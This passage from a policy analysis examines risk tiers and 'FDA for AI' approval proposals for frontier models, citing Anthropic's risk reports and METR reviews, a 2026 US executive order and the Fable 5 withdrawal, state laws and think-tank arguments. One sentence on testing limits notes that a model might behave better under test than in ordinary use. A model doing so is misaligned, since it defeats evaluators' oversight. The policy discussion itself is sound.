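At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full risk reports, and staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review, but Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not asked for one of the August report.

Outside evaluators can disagree publicly, within limits that vary by review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic did not do so, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November assessments, Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removal and whether the missing material mattered.

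Outside review has had some effect. After examining the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) published an updated review that anticipated changes by Anthropic. METR expected the company to revise the public report accordingly. But METR cannot stop a release, unlike a notified body, which can refuse the certificate a device maker needs to sell its product.

### A federal tier that nobody can read

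In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled the first signing ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives. Some critics feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement, although the order disclaims any such requirement.

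Within days the government stopped a release by other means. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Meanwhile, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI did not think this should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

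An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Others had reached the same view earlier. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two June cases as confirmation that the order had created an involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "arbitrary" and suspects that the administration was really pursuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The limits on OpenAI's model count somewhat against that suspicion. The Transformer article also notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

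The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objects that the system's workings are classified, so most of the developers' employees cannot read the rules their companies are following.

Fable 5 is the clearest case of an outside body overruling a developer's decision to release a model, and it shows that a government can act within three days. But the public does not know which capability put the model in the restricted tier or what evidence led to its removal from that tier. The government has good reason to keep some details secret, because a precise list of worrying hacking skills could help attackers. That does not justify hiding who decides, how long a review may take or how a company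 can appeal. Developers cannot prepare for requirements they haven't seen, and neither they nor the public can tell whether the government treats similar models alike.

### Size thresholds in California and New York

Two states have published criteria based on size. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its heaviest duties apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act originally used a developer's spending on computation, with a main threshold of $100 million. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025 brought it close to California's test, and the act is due to take effect in January 2027.

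Developers can work out in advance whether these laws apply to them, but neither training compute nor revenue measures danger. In California, a company with revenue of $50 million that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must report serious safety incidents and publish basic information about the model. It does not have to publish a safety framework, even if the model is as capable as those of much larger companies. The revenue test reduces paperwork for small companies, but it also places lighter duties on some models that may be just as dangerous.

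California's count includes computation the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other major changes, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training. Better prompts and new tools do not add to the total.

SB 53 also gives a developer's own tiers some legal force. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer does not follow the framework. But the developer still writes the thresholds, and it can keep its legal framework separate from its voluntary one. Anthropic covers SB 53's requirements in a separate document, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

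## Proposals for an "FDA for AI" and the objections to them

Frontier developers choose their own capability thresholds, and the US government has kept its framework for reviewing their models secret. Since at least 2017, lawyers and researchers have proposed a more formal system in which the riskiest AI products would need a public regulator's approval before release, as Class III devices need the FDA's.

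A regulator could also sort AI products by risk without making any of them wait for approval, and require only something lighter of the riskier ones, such as reporting accidents. Someone can therefore object to approval before release without objecting to risk tiers.

### Tutt's agency for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed a federal agency to regulate programs that learn from data. Even the people who build such programs often cannot predict or explain their behavior. Tutt argued that courts would struggle to decide who was to blame for an accident, and that lawsuits would correct dangerous products too slowly. He favored a single agency over several because the same algorithm might one day both drive a car and fly an aircraft.

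The agency could sort algorithms into five types:

| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows fixed instructions |
| 1 | Grey box | Not fully fixed, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Matches or exceeds human intelligence |
| 4 | Singularity | Can repeatedly improve itself |

The agency would not scrutinize most algorithms. Some of the riskiest would need its approval before sale, and it could attach conditions, such as allowing a driving program only on highways. Using an algorithm for an unapproved purpose could bring legal penalties, whereas US device law lets doctors use devices off-label.

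Tutt wanted the agency to consider danger as well as complexity, but his scale sorts algorithms only by how predictable, explainable and intelligent they are. The Therac-25's program followed fixed instructions, so it would be Type 0, while a program that recommends films could be Type 2. The 1976 device law handles this better because it also considers potential harm.

One of Tutt's sample standards shows how hard it can be to prove safety in advance. A self-driving car would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. If such accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, a maker whose cars had none at all would still need this many miles of driving to meet the standard:

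−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.13 × 10^−8) ≈ 265 million

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need more than two and a half years to drive enough test miles, and a major software update might require starting again. This is a problem for approval before release but not for assigning risk tiers, since a regulator can put a driving program in a high tier without knowing its accident rate.

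Some critics thought it was too soon to regulate. Tutt replied that "too soon" would quickly become "too late." Tutt also pointed to the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company sold an untested medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The following year Congress required new drugs to be reviewed before sale. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* also credits that law with building public trust.

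### What the Ada Lovelace Institute would copy

Most proposals for an "FDA for AI" have drug approval in mind. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, looks instead at how the FDA oversees Class III devices, especially software. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and applies five features of that oversight to foundation models, another name for general-purpose AI models:

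| Feature of Class III oversight | Version for foundation models |
|---|---|
| More scrutiny for riskier and newer products | Audits at every stage, from training data to finished applications |
| Contact with the developer from an early stage | Notice to the regulator before a large training run |
| Wide access to the developer's information | Access to models and test results for regulators and outside evaluators |
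| The developer has to prove its case | Approval before general release |
| Benefits weighed against risks | Light requirements at first, stricter ones as the regulator learns |

The best time for an approval decision is after a risk becomes visible but before it can spread. The institute would therefore put the main decision just before a model's general release. Regulators such as the FDA would make a second decision about high-risk applications. Until technical standards exist, developers could submit audits, the results of attempts to make the model misbehave, and evidence from a trial release to a small group.

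The institute acknowledges the FDA's weaknesses. The agency focuses on direct harm to patients and pays less attention to discrimination or effects on society as a whole. Successive predicates can become less and less like the original device. Often only large companies can afford approval, and the FDA sometimes depends on experts with ties to industry. The consultancy McKinsey, for example, advised the agency on opioid policy while working for opioid makers.

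To reduce these problems, the institute suggests lighter rules for small companies with few users, more independent experts, and mandatory fees to fund the regulator. The AI Now Institute, which has also studied the FDA as a model for regulating AI, is warier of fees. It points out that the FDA has to submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which gives those companies leverage.

The FDA also does not usually apply full Class III oversight. It puts nearly all AI devices in Class II, and for decades it did not enforce the Class III review for metal-on-metal hips. An agency that copied the FDA's usual practice would clear most new AI models because they resembled older ones.

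### Where AI differs from drugs and devices

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that approval affects how companies behave as well as whether they can sell a product. The regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company can go ahead, so the company tests more thoroughly than it otherwise would. A drug company also has reason to behave well because it will need approval for its next product.

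FDA-style approval works for drugs because regulators can identify the product and its maker, and usually know what might go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet.

One objection to an "FDA for AI" is that an AI product is harder to define than a drug. A drug molecule stays the same after approval, but other companies can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide when the result counts as a new product, and whether an accident with one version is evidence about the others. Risk tiers face the same objection, since a regulator must also define what it is assigning to a tier. But a regulator can revise a tier as a model changes, while an approval depends on tests of a particular version.

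**Harms with unknown probabilities.** Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and they can use large trials to measure how often it happens. People can name some possible harms from frontier AI but cannot estimate their probability, which is called Knightian uncertainty. There may also be harms nobody has thought of. Testers tend to look for dangers they already have in mind, much as banking stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a big enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

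If the probability of harm is unknown, that is mainly a problem for approval, because a regulator cannot weigh a model's benefits against risks it cannot estimate. Tiers can be based on the severity of harm alone, as the IEC's software classes are. Harms that nobody has imagined are a problem for both approval and tiering.

Some risks from AI spread beyond the user. A thief could copy and use an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. A model built in a country with weak rules could do harm elsewhere. Approval just before release comes too late to prevent theft, so Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring it earlier, for large training runs or data centres. The risk of theft is a good reason for the highest tier to cover development as well as release.

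Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could overcome some of these problems. Frontier models are expensive to train, so there may be few developers to watch, and the companies that supply their computing power could help detect large training runs. Monitoring would be harder if training became cheaper. Regulators could start with lighter rules, such as registration and accident reporting, and learn how to define and test models before they try to approve them. US drug law developed in a similar way. The 1906 law let the government act only after a drug was on sale. Congress added review before sale in 1938 and required proof of effectiveness in 1962.

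Countries would also need similar rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that competition between countries does not always weaken standards, since Europe moved towards America's stricter approach to drugs.

They consider the two most serious obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established signs that a model could cause a catastrophe. Even drug regulators struggle with enforcement. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Poor enforcement would also weaken a tiered system for AI, whatever duties each tier imposed.

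Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge a weakness in their gradual approach. If the first serious accident is a catastrophe, regulators may not get to learn from smaller ones.

### Reviewing models or applications

In a memo based on a meeting of experts who did not always agree, the AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style review suits applications better than the base models underneath them. An application has a known purpose, so a reviewer can check whether it is safe and works, but nobody can list every possible harm from a base model in advance. The institute would at least require documentation of base models, including their training data. It also suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide than the FDA.

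It also calls for developers to show that their products do some good, which safety tests alone cannot establish. The benefits should extend beyond the buyer, because the people an AI system is used on often did not choose it. An employer, for example, may be happy with a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly.

The Ada Lovelace Institute would review applications too, but argues that leaving everything to that stage is too late. By then a flaw in the base model may have reached many products. Which review works better depends on the harm:

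| Possible harm | Review of the base model | Review of the application |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool marks down women | May show a general bias | Can test the actual scores |
| A symptom checker misses heart attacks | May show gaps in medical knowledge | Can test the advice patients get |
| Many products share a security flaw | Could find it once, before it spreads | Each reviewer has to find it |
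| A user gets help making a weapon | Can test for this ability | May never happen, since a general chatbot is enough |

The AI Now Institute's argument is convincing for the first two harms but not for the last two. It is a reason not to require approval of base models, but they could still be put in tiers. The EU AI Act already has separate tiers for systems and models, and it does not require approval before a powerful model is released.

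AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* also warns of "check-box certification", in which companies complete the paperwork and regulators neglect the powers they already have. That could happen in any tier whose main duty is paperwork, whether or not the tier requires approval.

### Kim's three options for medical AI

Kim's question is narrower, since the FDA already regulates medical AI. Kim considers three ways to do it better.

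The first proposal is to reform device law, mainly through stricter rules on predicates and on uses the maker has not proposed. Kim doubts that checking devices after sale can replace testing them beforehand, because the FDA's past attempts at monitoring produced incomplete and unreliable data. The FDA also piloted a faster route for software from nine companies that it judged to have good safety practices. When it ended the pilot, it conceded that it lacked the legal authority to go further.

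The second option is to regulate medical AI as a drug. A doctor can judge a new use for a catheter from its width and flow rate, but has to test a drug to find out what it does. Kim argues that AI models are more like drugs in this respect. Testing could be cheaper than a drug trial, because developers can often test many models on the same patient records. But the FDA's drug centre has little expertise in AI, and drug law would be poorly suited to software updates.

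Regulating AI as a drug would also largely remove the risk tiers, because new drugs need approval whether they treat hay fever or cancer. Unless Congress made exceptions, a snoring app could need the same kind of approval application as a program that detects strokes.

Kim's third option is a new FDA centre for medical AI, which could collect test data and set standards. It would also be better placed to deal with products that start to do a doctor's job, such as software that plans and carries out treatment. Kim prefers this option in the long run but admits that the FDA, which lost many staff in 2025, is unlikely to make it a priority. A new centre would not solve the problem of weak evidence by itself, because its staff would have to keep clearing AI devices by comparing them with devices already on the market unless Congress also changed the 510(k) rules.

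### Delay, competition and free speech

In May 2026, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested releasing new models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written in response, argues that caution can cause deaths. Its example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. The agency then took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. People blame officials when an approved drug causes harm, but rarely when patients die waiting for approval.

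The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model may stay in use. This exaggerates the problem, because the drug figure includes years of research, starting with discovery. A fairer comparison is the FDA's median time for a De Novo device request, which is 372 days. Even that would take up most of a model's useful life, so an AI regulator would have to work much faster.

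People could keep using the previous model during a review, so in many cases they would miss only the new model's improvements. That is a smaller loss than having no treatment, but it could still matter to a hospital that needs the new model to find security flaws. Rogers's findings support the critics' claim that lighter review encourages innovation, but they come from device types the FDA already understood well. Delay is an argument against requiring approval, not against using tiers, which can reduce delay by limiting review to the few models that might do severe harm.

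The essay also argues that approval favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long waits. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts this, and Rogers found that inexperienced companies gained most when the FDA moved devices to a lower risk class. This creates a trade-off, because Carpenter and Ezell think approval may work best in an industry with only a few large companies. The objection applies mainly to approval, but expensive duties in any tier would have a similar effect. Exempting small companies would help, as long as the exemption did not cover models with dangerous abilities.

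One objection is that AI models produce text and images, so requiring permission to release one could be an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The AI Now Institute suggests that a rule about selling products may be safer under the First Amendment than one about marketing them. This only partly answers the objection, because a law requiring permission to sell books would also restrict speech. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon is easier to defend than judging whether its answers are acceptable. The free speech objection is much stronger against requiring approval than against a tier that requires testing or accident reports.

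The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that officials would use the approval process to punish companies they disliked. Officials could do the same with risk tiers if they were free to decide which models belonged in each. But Cato thinks the informal system that emerged in June 2026 is worse in some ways, because an FDA-style process would at least have rules set by Congress, published reasons and a way to appeal.

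Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, thinks the comparison with the FDA was misleading from the start. An early draft of the president's order would have had the National Security Agency test models in secret, whereas the FDA is a civilian agency that consults the public on its rules and has to defend its decisions in court.

Cato wants Congress to replace the informal system with one that covers only "significant risks". To write that law, Congress would have to define which models pose such risks, which would create a risk tier.
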